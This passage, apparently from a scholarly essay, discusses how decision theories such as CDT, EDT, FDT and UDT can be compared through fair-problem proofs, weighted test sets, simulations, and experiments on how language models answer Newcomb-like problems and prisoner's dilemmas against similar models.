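The third requirement suits a supporter of TDT or FDT because it keeps a problem in which those theories do well and removes problems built to beat them. The fourth suits a supporter of CDT for the opposite reason.

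### Proofs about fair problems

Researchers have formalized these arguments with provability logic, which also describes programs like FairBot. They write the agent and the problem as formulas that can refer to each other. A problem is provably fair if the axioms prove that any two agents that take the same action in it get the same outcome.

For any theory T that they can write in this way, there is an "evil" problem in which the agent gets the second-best outcome if she does what T would choose in the same problem, and the best outcome otherwise. The problem is provably fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's act. T gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always performs some other act gets the best. So no theory of this kind can be optimal in every provably fair problem. Although the problem's definition refers to T's choice in that same problem, a theorem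 of provability logic guarantees that the definition has exactly one solution. The contradiction that affects CDT doesn't arise, because T responds only to what the axioms can prove.

There are also positive results for updateless decision theory (UDT). Like FDT, UDT chooses a policy as if it were setting that policy everywhere the agent's procedure runs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version based on proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it checks each policy in turn and adopts the first that provably leads to that outcome.

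They apply it to a case of blackmail. A researcher who has read the agent's code can plant a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will plant it only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing, and it adopts a policy of refusing to pay because that provably leads to this outcome. If its policy were to pay, the researcher would predict this and plant the virus.

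*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that in any provably fair problem, UDT does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms are true and can prove what the rival does and gets. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the axioms prove that the rival performs a certain act and gets a certain outcome.
2. Because the problem is provably fair, the axioms also prove that any agent who performs this act gets this outcome.
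3. The UDT agent can therefore prove that it would get this outcome by performing the same act.
4. Since it considers better outcomes first, it either performs an act that leads to this outcome or has already found one that leads to a better outcome.

According to a comment on the post, adding a sufficiently strong statement that the axioms are consistent removes the need to tailor them to each rival. PrudentBot's extra axiom is the simplest example of such a statement.

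This is consistent with the existence of evil problems. For any given problem, we can choose axioms strong enough for UDT to solve it. But once UDT's axioms are fixed, someone can build an evil problem that this version of UDT fails. A version with stronger axioms can solve that problem, but it has an evil problem of its own. The same happens in arithmetic, where adding an axiom to settle one unprovable statement always leaves others.

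### What the positive results assume

The UDT agent has to know whether a proof exists, which no real computer can always determine. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. But their version also needs a provable outcome for each good policy, so it has trouble when outcomes involve chance and doesn't cover a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

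The optimality proof also fails when the environment searches for proofs about the agent instead of running it. Suppose one problem rewards the agent only if the axioms prove that it presses a button, and another rewards it only if they prove that it doesn't. A program that always presses wins the first, and one that never presses wins the second, but no proof-based theory using the same axioms can win both. The method of levels from the previous section shows why. To win both, the theory would have to press at every level in one problem and at no level in the other. But at level 0 every statement counts as provable, so the two problems are indistinguishable to the theory and it does the same thing in each.

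Other agents can also respond to a theory's reputation. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that UDT predicts very well, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Nobody designed the game to punish UDT, but a program known for always writing 5 would probably have done better. A rule against rewards that depend on the agent's theory would therefore exclude some situations that agents could actually face.

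A deeper difficulty is how to define what "would happen" if a program did something it never does. Suppose a program always picks the lowest of three prizes. It can be proved from the axioms that the program never picks the middle one. Since anything follows from a false assumption, it can also be proved that picking the middle prize would bring the highest payoff, and the procedure may name that as the program's best choice. Soares and Fallenstein explain that UDT does not make this mistake about itself, provided the axioms are consistent, but they know of no satisfactory general account of such hypothetical choices.

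The formal definition of fairness also favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's own code. Changing the agent's act then changes the prediction, so the problem reduces to a rule that pays $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Under this definition, the problem is provably fair and taking one box is optimal. A causal decision theorist will object that the definition lets the prediction vary with the act, even though the agent cannot affect the prediction at the time of choosing. Holding the prediction fixed would make two-boxing optimal, but one-boxers would object to that.

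Both sides can agree to exclude problems whose payoffs depend on which theory an agent uses, such as Discrimination. This fairness restriction is neutral, but every theory still loses on some of the remaining problems, so it cannot produce a universal winner. To apply the further restrictions proposed, we must decide whether to hold the prediction, the contents of the boxes or the agent's beliefs fixed when we compare two agents, which is largely what the two sides disagree about.

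## Can a set of test environments be chosen without deciding the result?

No decision theory does best on every problem, even if we exclude problems whose payoffs depend on which theory an agent uses. An experimenter can still compare agents by their average earnings over a test set, which is a collection of problems with a weight for each. The weights can decide the ranking even when there are only two problems.

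### A test set with two problems

The first problem is Newcomb's, with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent takes one box and averages $990,000, while a CDT agent takes both and averages $11,000. The second is a smoking lesion problem in which smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent. The EDT agent abstains and the CDT agent smokes. The lesion is equally common among both kinds of agent, so they get cancer equally often and the EDT agent ends up $1,000 worse off.

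If the two problems are equally common, EDT comes first by an average of $489,000. They tie when there are 979 smoking problems for each Newcomb problem, and CDT comes first if Newcomb problems are any rarer.

The experimenter also chooses the prizes. If the opaque box holds a smaller prize, EDT gains less from Newcomb's problem, and CDT can rank first even when that problem is fairly common.

| Prize in the opaque box | EDT's lead in Newcomb's problem | Share of Newcomb problems at which the ranking flips |
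|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $979,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $97,000 | 1% |
| $10,000 | $8,800 | 10% |
| $2,000 | $960 | 51% |

For a predictor with accuracy p, the share in the last column is $1,000 ÷ ((2p − 1) × prize). A problem's effect on the ranking is its frequency multiplied by the difference between the two agents' earnings on it, so doubling that difference has the same effect as including the problem twice as often. Problems on which the two agents make the same choice add the same amount to both totals, so they never change which agent is ahead.

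An experimenter could try to remove the effect of scale by counting how many problems each agent wins. The ranking then flips at 50%, whatever the prizes, but a loss of $1,000 counts as much as a gain of $979,000. She could instead rescale each problem so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. The result then depends on how bad cancer is. If cancer costs $1,000,000, the ranking still flips at 1 in 980, but if it costs $9,000, the ranking flips at about 9%. Yet both agents get cancer equally often, so its cost is irrelevant to which chose better.

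If one person faces all the problems, her preferences determine how much each outcome matters, but in a test set the author usually just picks the stakes.

An FDT agent takes one box and smokes, so it never falls behind either rival in this set, whatever weights the problems are given. An EDT agent that notices its own craving does equally well. But if the experimenter adds Skalse's two boxes, which are filled so as to defeat FDT, the FDT agent gets $1,000 from them and the other agents get $2,000. If Skalse's problem is more common than the smoking problem, FDT then falls behind the EDT agent that abstains from smoking.

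### Environments that simulate the agent

An experimenter could weight problems by a general rule, such as giving simpler ones more weight, instead of choosing the weights by hand. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence this way, by its weighted performance over all suitable environments that a computer could run. Their environments respond only to what the agent does.

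Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, added environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other situations. These "extended environments" include Newcomb's problem, and Alexander and colleagues note that one-boxing is the best strategy when the problem takes this form. Their aim was to measure how well agents take account of their own hypothetical behaviour, not to compare decision theories. An agent's score is:

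- the sum over all suitable extended environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the agent's total reward in an environment and must lie between −1 and 1 for every agent. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

In Tempting Button, one of their examples, the agent sees a button on a quarter of turns, and gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button, and the environment simulates the agent to find out whether it would have pushed one. The agent gets −1 if it would have and 1 if it wouldn't. Pushing a button that is there brings a reward and has no bad effects, so CDT recommends pushing. But an agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages 0.5. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.24 and −0.50.

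The ranking of these two policies depends on how often the button appears. If it appears with probability b, always pushing earns 2b − 1 per turn and never pushing earns 1 − 2b. Never pushing is better at the 25% that Alexander and colleagues chose, but always pushing would be better at any probability above 50%.

They also released a software library of 25 extended environments. In an early version of the paper, they ran six agents for 100,000 steps in each environment and in its "opposite", which multiplies every reward by −1. The opposites ensure that an agent that ignores its environment scores 0. They weighted every environment equally. A2C, DQN and PPO are widely used learning algorithms, and the Q-learner is a value-based learner of the kind that Bell and colleagues studied.

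| Agent | Score | Score with "reality check" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| Q-learner | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| Random choice | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The highest-scoring program responds to each observation with the first action that has never led to punishment after that observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to the library's lack of sophistication. In the final version of the paper, they call such environments too simplistic for practical tests and combine two of them with CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task.

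The last column shows the effect of a small change to each agent. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether its record contains an act it would not have taken. If so, it repeats its first act forever. An agent's real record never contains such an act, so the change makes no difference in an ordinary environment. But extended environments can simulate the agent with a record that does. The change raised the scores of all four learning algorithms and moved DQN ahead of the Q-learner.

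Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that this improvement depends on the environments in the library. The modified agents would score badly in environments that punish agents for freezing when their record is impossible. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived and expect them to have little influence under a suitable weighting. Barasz and colleagues dismissed TrollBot on similar grounds. Both replies depend on some standard for what counts as contrived.

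### Simple in which language?

Weighting by simplicity is supposed to provide that standard, but the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Newcomb's problem takes only a few symbols in a language with a built-in command for running a copy of the agent, but it may take many more in a language without one.

In the two-problem test set, a one-bit difference in program length can change which theory comes first. A single character of ordinary text usually takes eight bits. Suppose both problems keep their original payoffs, scaled down by the same factor. If the shortest program for Newcomb's problem is nine bits longer than the one for the smoking problem, Newcomb's problem gets 1/512 of the smoking problem's weight and EDT comes first. If the program is ten bits longer, Newcomb's problem gets 1/1,024 of that weight and CDT comes first.

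Switching between two general-purpose languages can change a program's shortest length by at most the length of a translator between them. A translator normally takes far more than ten bits, so the ranking can still depend on the choice of language.

Alexander and colleagues prove that the choice of language can matter even for two agents that would act alike in every situation either could reach. They describe an environment that simulates each agent after an act it would never take, and pays 1 if the simulated agent then makes a certain move. One agent gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the language makes this environment's program extremely short, the environment gets nearly all the weight. They add that nobody knows what would make a reference language natural. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so an experimenter could only approximate these weights.

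### Drawing games at random

Another way to avoid choosing problems by hand is to draw their payoffs at random. Galeazzi and Franke, in *Smart Representations*, did this to compare general rules for choosing under uncertainty. They generated 100,000 symmetric games between two players with two acts each, and drew every payoff from the whole numbers from 0 to 10. They began with three rules:

- *Expected value*: treat the other player's acts as equally likely, and take the act with the highest average payoff.
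- *Maximin*: take the act whose worst payoff is highest.
- *Regret minimisation*: take the act that could fall short of the best reply by the smallest amount.

Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose the first act, 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Maximin ranks the two acts equally, because either could earn nothing. Regret minimisation recommends the second act, because it could earn at most 1 less than the first, while the first could earn 2 less than the second.

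In Galeazzi and Franke's simulations, whether the expected-value and regret rules scored equally depended on how many acts the games had. With two acts, the two rules always make the same choice, and each averaged about 6.66 per game, compared with 6.49 for maximin. In games with between two and ten acts, the expected-value rule averaged 6.91 against a regret minimiser, while regret minimisation averaged 6.57 against the same opponent.

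Galeazzi and Franke had pointed out in an earlier paper, *Smart Transformations* (2015), that such averages depend on how often the simulation samples each type of game. They looked for a result that did not, and proved that regret minimisation does better than maximin in symmetric games with two acts. The later, more general version of the theorem allows payoffs from any set of at least three values, so an experimenter cannot reverse this ranking by changing the scale.

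Whoever chooses the games can still reverse the result by changing the mixture. The proof requires independent draws from a single distribution, which makes certain pairs of games equally likely. Suppose instead that most games resemble one in which both players get 10 if both choose the first act and 5 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first act gets nothing and the other gets 3. Maximin recommends the second act and regret minimisation the first. In a population of maximin players, each gets 5, while a newcomer who minimises regret gets nothing. Drawing payoffs at random produces only one possible mixture, and the randomness doesn't make it neutral.

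These games also cannot separate CDT from EDT. The players' beliefs about each other do not depend on their own choices, so in all 100,000 games the two theories would recommend the same choices to players with the same precise beliefs. An experimenter could add random correlations between each agent's act and the state of the world, but she would then have to decide how many came from predictors and how many from common causes such as a lesion. This matters because two problems with the same payoffs and correlations can still differ in whether an agent gains by having a different decision theory.

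### How often do people face predictors?

If no abstract rule supplies neutral weights, the experimenter could weight problems by how often they occur in real life. The online essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm* argues that most problems people face are Newcomb-like. It accepts that nobody is a perfect mind-reader, but points out that other people often know something about how we decide, through channels we do not directly control. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post, denies that anything in the world resembles Newcomb's problem, and argues that the best formulation of the problem could never be realised.

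The timid self-driving car is one of the better candidates for a real case. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars, and argue that similar effects are common wherever AI systems deal with people or with one another. They also give the example of recommendation systems, where a user may avoid a cat video she would like to watch because she knows the system would then fill her page with cat videos. Meyer and colleagues also argue that a Newcomb-like model suits interactions between people and machines.

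In the car's case, assertive driving corresponds to one-boxing. It does slightly worse than cautious driving whatever the other drivers expect, but drivers who expect it are less likely to cut in. Suppose the payoffs are the 10, 0, 15 and 5 that Bell and colleagues use for Newcomb's problem, and that other drivers recognise the car's policy with probability w and otherwise act independently of it. An assertive policy then earns 10w − 5 more than a cautious one, so it is better only if other drivers recognise it more than half the time. With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, it would be better if they recognised it more than 0.1% of the time.

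The rarity of accurate predictors matters more when the prizes are closer in size. Shafir and Tversky's rule was about 70% accurate, which is more than enough with the usual prizes but less than the 75% needed with the payoffs Bell and colleagues use. Bell and colleagues also point out that most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions rather than its policy.

CDT and EDT can also agree when an agent is predictable. Engineers who choose a driving policy for a new fleet and entrants who submit a program to a tournament will both affect what others come to expect, so under CDT they should take those expectations into account. The theories disagree only about how to treat expectations that the present choice cannot change. Much of the evidence that people and machines respond to one another's reputations is therefore of little use for estimating how often CDT and EDT disagree.

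Even an accurate count of Newcomb-like problems would not provide the weights. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* defines the class to include any case where a choice is correlated with an outcome other than through the choice's direct physical consequences. Its most realistic example is perhaps voting, because a large electorate probably includes some people who think like the voter. But the definition also covers cases where genes affect behaviour, as in the smoking lesion problem. Both problems in the test set are therefore Newcomb-like, although one favours EDT and the other favours CDT.

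How often agents face each kind of environment may also differ between populations. Other programs can inspect a software agent's code, and its programmers can build prediction into its surroundings. In *Pseudo-visibility*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) propose training video-game characters to ignore certain players by simulating what each character would do if the player were invisible and penalising the character for acting differently. Environments that respond to such simulations could be common for software and nearly absent for people.

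An engineer can reasonably weight test problems by how often her own product will face them. It is harder to see why those frequencies should determine which act is rational. If Newcomb's problem went from 1 in 900 of the test problems to 1 in 1,000, the ranking of CDT and EDT would reverse, even though no agent's reasons in either problem would have changed.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

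In their standard form, the "no free lunch" theorems about search and learning state that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible environment has the same weight. *The roots of rationality* summarises the theorems as showing that no optimisation algorithm can be optimal across all possible settings, because any assumption an algorithm relies on is misleading in some environment.

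Suppose that in each of ten rounds, one of two acts scores 1 point and the other scores 0. All 1,024 possible sequences of winning acts are equally likely. One program repeats whichever act won the last round, and another always switches away from it. Both average exactly 5 points, because past rounds carry no information about the next one.

This does not mean that all decision theories are equally good. The programs in the example do not know which act will have the better payoff, whereas a decision theory starts from the agent's beliefs about what each act will bring. Suppose an agent with accurate beliefs chooses between gaining $10 and gaining $1, and then between losing $10 and losing $1. An agent who follows any of the main theories gains $10 and loses $1, while one who always does the reverse gains $1 and loses $10. The agents do not tie, even though the second problem turns the gains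 in the first into losses.

The theories tie if the test set includes every way of rewarding and punishing agents for the theory they use. For each problem that gives followers of CDT a bonus, another gives the same bonus to followers of EDT. Scores can therefore rank the theories only if the set of environments is restricted in some way, which is one reason people have tried to define fair problems.

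Even given the theorems, some restrictions may be less arbitrary than others. Alexander and colleagues note that the theorems do not apply to their library, because it gives equal weight to 25 environments and none to any others. The same is true of any ordinary test set. Its scores can reveal real differences between agents, but only relative to the problems its author included, and the theorems do not determine which problems to include.

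### Reporting where the ranking flips

A single average doesn't show how much weight each problem was given, so an experimenter could also report each agent's earnings on each problem and the weights at which the ranking changes. Knight and colleagues did something similar when they added new entrants to Axelrod's tournament and counted how often Tit for Tat still won.

In the two-problem set with a $10,000 prize, the ranking of CDT and EDT flips when Newcomb problems make up about 10% of the set if the predictor is 99% accurate, or about 25% if it is 70% accurate. A reader can conclude that CDT earns more with either predictor if they think the true share is below 10%, or that EDT does if they think it is above 25%. A reader whose estimate lies between the two figures needs to know how accurate the predictor is.

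This kind of report can also identify results that do not depend on the weights. FDT earns at least as much as CDT and EDT on both problems, so neither beats it under any weighting. That result may not hold in a larger set, as adding Skalse's boxes showed. A careful experimenter would therefore vary the problems as well as their weights, and would include problems suggested by supporters of each theory. She would also test more than one version of each agent, because an EDT agent that observes its craving removes CDT's only advantage in the two-problem set.

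These checks don't determine what the experimenter should measure. All the flip points above compare agents who already had their decision theories when the predictor filled the boxes. If the experimenter instead sets each agent's act after the boxes are filled, the acts that CDT recommends earn $1,000 more in both problems, so the ranking is the same whatever the weights.

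## What do experiments with language models add?

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and its developers then train it further to be useful and well behaved. Nobody programs a decision theory into it, so an experimenter who asks it about Newcomb's problem is measuring how it tends to answer. She doesn't have to decide in advance what a CDT or EDT agent believes, as the author of a coded agent does. But without payoffs, the model's answer is closer to a case verdict, and the model's training text probably includes much of the published debate.

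### Capability and attitude

The main set of test questions is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), most of which Oesterheld wrote. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 that measure attitudes. All are handwritten and multiple-choice.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a capability question about whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. If she follows EDT, she has a reason to, because EDT agents prefer not to see the contents. The paper also quotes an attitude question about whether to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of oneself that moves later but can't see the first move. CDT and EDT disagree about that, so the research organisation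 Epoch AI leaves attitude questions out of its scores. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, gets 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister version Mythos 5 confirms a correlation that Oesterheld and co-authors found earlier. Models that answer more capability questions correctly also more often prefer EDT's answers to CDT's. Both rates rise when a model uses more computation to reason.

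The scoring compares only CDT and EDT, however, and FDT agrees with EDT on most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer in ten of them.

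In one such case, a perfect predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million. A scandal would cost her $150 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and she will pay, or if there is a scandal and she won't pay. Paying would therefore be evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends it. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and Mythos 5 rejected EDT's answer. Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT, though it had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends on these questions.

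An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits that suggestion less well. Cooper sorted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and thought that EDT and FDT gave the same answer to 13 of them. Cooper had set aside some questions that measure attitudes poorly. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example. An AI assistant notices that a program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as a CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could give it too.

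### Cooperation with a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models cooperate when told that the other player resembles them. Their main game was a single prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the 2013 tournament. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, and that the other agent could see this too. They chose the percentage themselves, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and collected ten answers from each model at each level.

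When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | rises from 0% to 100%, becoming complete at a similarity between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to 0% |
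| GPT-5.4 mini | stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | mixed throughout, rising slowly |

Many of the models' written explanations treat the similarity, s, as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few assume that the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 75%.

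Changing the payoffs helps separate these readings. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and the lone defector's payoff to 6, the thresholds became 20% and 60%. With payoffs of 10 and 11, they became 10% and 55%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%, as the first reading predicts.

Kundu and colleagues turn that reading into an equilibrium concept. A shared strategy is stable at similarity b if no player would gain by switching to a different one, assuming that each opponent makes the same switch with probability b. At b = 0 this is the usual Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. At b = 1 it gives the choice that EDT recommends to exact copies. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of how models behave, since a causal decision theorist would reject it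 as advice.

The description is less accurate with three players. In a public goods game, each player keeps 1 point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Above 50%, the calculation again favours contributing, and Gemini usually did so from 60% upwards. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether.

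The other three games gave mixed results. In the Traveller's Dilemma, where two sellers can undercut each other's prices, DeepSeek mostly undercut a partner that was supposedly 100% similar. In Stag Hunt, where two players do best if both take a risky option, models often took it when they saw no similarity score but were more cautious when the score was low. In Chicken, where two drivers crash if neither gives way, most models gave way more often after seeing almost any score.

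### Where the similarity score comes from

Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar the models were. Five of the models answered 150 questions from each of four tests, and the researchers calculated how often each pair gave the same answer. Alternatively, they showed one model another's answers and explanations, but not its own, and asked it to rate how similar the two models were. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the resulting similarity score. The table shows average payoffs, where 1 means that both always defect and 2 means that both always cooperate.

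| Source of the questions | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the academic questions, payoffs rose from 1.02 to 1.62 although the players were the same. The models gave different answers but rated one another as highly similar. Neither score directly measures how often two models will make the same move in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every stated similarity, for example, so a high score misleads a model that plays against it.

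As a control, Kundu and colleagues told the models that some similarity scores came from comparing sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about a player. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when these scores were high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a score may work merely as a persuasive label. However, the models were still told that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar, so a model could have believed this while ignoring where the score supposedly came from.

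Other controls suggest more clearly that wording influenced the models' choices. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers reworded every similarity level as a difference ("30% different" instead of "70% similar"), Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% different.

### Evidence, concern or imitation

A model could cooperate because its choice is evidence about the other player's, because it cares about the other player, or because it is repeating what people have written about such games. General concern for others doesn't fit the results. Nearly all the models defected when the prompt did not mention similarity, even though cooperating always increases the players' combined points.

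Concern for similar agents is harder to rule out. Suppose a model adds s times the other player's points to its own, where s is the similarity between the two players. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2s and defecting 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting 1 + s. In both cases cooperating is better when s is above 50%, the same threshold as before. The thresholds in the two games with larger rewards also stay at 20% and 10%. A CDT agent with these preferences would therefore behave exactly like a selfish EDT agent in all three games.

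The models' explanations support the evidential reading. Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the explanations, and it marked personal gain as an important consideration throughout, but the players' combined welfare only rarely. At high similarity, up to 96% of a model's explanations included the argument that players in the same position would reach the same decision. But *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from 2025, warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

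A better experiment would separately vary whether the model's choice is correlated with its partner's and who benefits from that choice. The experimenter could tell a model that its partner is an exact copy but that a coin toss will decide the partner's move. Evidential reasoning then recommends defecting, while concern for copies still favours cooperating. The experimenter could also replace the partner with a predictor, so that nobody else gains from the model's choice.

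Detecting imitation requires problems in which the familiar answer is wrong under every theory. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, comes close. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. The author then reduced the larger prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes. Grok calculated roughly the right values but still took one box, which is the usual one-boxer's answer but not what any of the three theories recommends. However, the author asked each model only once or twice and did not specify the predictor's accuracy, and with a perfect predictor, taking one box would still be $1 better.

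Imitation can't fully explain these results, because the cooperating models responded to changes in the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues let Gemini reason for longer, it also switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating, as the calculation predicts. Models can apply a principle to new numbers, but they may have learned it from people.

### Borrowed verdicts

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 samples when asked which decision theory is correct. Professional philosophers are far more divided over Newcomb's problem. FDT is associated with LessWrong, whose discussions are freely available online, so the models may be repeating that community's views. Whatever the explanation, agreement among seven models trained on overlapping text is much weaker evidence than seven people reaching the same conclusion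 separately.

New questions make it harder for a model to repeat a memorized answer, though it can still apply a memorized argument. Most of DTBench's questions are original, and a Latvian thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, uses an algorithm to vary the stories and payoffs. The thesis also reports scores of 93.8% on EDT questions but only 48.7% on CDT questions, so an apparent preference for EDT may partly reflect difficulty in applying CDT.

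Further training can change a model's verdicts. In the Kimi experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages −0.07 and a defector 1.07. The method favours defection because, like the value-based learners of Bell and colleagues, it gives credit to single acts.

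After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, the trained model answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. Mentioning LessWrong reversed this verdict. The trained model never answered yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, although most people there recommend cooperating.

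### Does the preference of capable models favour EDT?

People reasonably give more weight to the judgement of someone who understands a subject well. Models that are better at working out what each theory recommends tend to favour EDT over CDT, and the same model favours EDT more often when it reasons for longer. Differences in training between models can't explain the effect of longer reasoning, because the model's training is the same however long it reasons. If models favoured EDT only because they were confused, they should favour it less often when they reason for longer.

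But more reasoning may just make a model better at applying whatever view its training favours. A model that misunderstands many questions will answer partly at random. As it misunderstands fewer, its answers will move towards the trained view, whether that is EDT or CDT. An experimenter could test this by giving the retrained Kimi more time to reason. If it then gave CDT's answer more often, the same kind of trend would support the opposite theory.

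The capability questions also don't test whether a model can evaluate the arguments for each theory, which it must do to judge which theory is right. A convinced defender of CDT could answer all 407 correctly. Cooper and colleagues have a separate test that compares models' ratings of arguments, some about decision theory, with experts' ratings. Even the best models score well below the estimated ceiling on that test.

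Even someone who accepts the inference should be cautious about concluding that it favours EDT, since Mythos 5 usually followed FDT when it thought the two theories recommended different choices. A more informative experiment would be to train models of increasing capability on text that omits the debate over Newcomb's problem and similar cases. If the stronger models still favoured one-boxing, they could not have copied that answer from the debate.

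## Can simulation results replace intuitions about cases?

Experiments with language models mostly collect verdicts, which philosophers already had. Tournaments, learning programs and simulations of Newcomb's problem produce scores instead. The argument for letting scores settle the dispute runs like this:

1. The purpose of a decision theory is to guide agents to their ends.
2. Simulations can measure how well each theory does this.
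3. The theory whose followers do best on average is the correct account of rational choice.
4. So scores, and not case verdicts, should decide between the theories.

Premise 2 faces practical difficulties because an experimenter has to choose a test set and decide whether to vary acts or theories. But even perfect measurements would be evidence about rationality only if premise 3 is true.

### From average success to rationality

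Greene considers the economist Thomas Schelling a forerunner of this approach. In 1960 Schelling described a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Matching on heads is as good as matching on tails, so under standard game theory the players should pick at random, which wins half the time. In practice most people say heads. If 90% do, two strangers match 82% of the time. No axiom of rational choice favors heads, but Schelling held that the best rule players can find, "whatever its rationalization, is consequently a rational rule".

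Schelling's game gives premise 3 only limited support. A player who expects her partner to say heads has an ordinary causal reason to say heads too, so CDT and EDT both recommend it. In Newcomb's problem, the rule with the best average result doesn't recommend the act with the best effects, and the game doesn't show which of the two matters.

Christopher Meacham, who proposed "cohesive" decision theory, states a weaker principle. If we expect people who use one theory to be generally richer than people who use another, that is "a prima facie reason" to favour the first theory. Other reasons can outweigh this one, and a strong verdict about a case might do so. Under this principle, simulation scores count as evidence but don't replace verdicts about cases.

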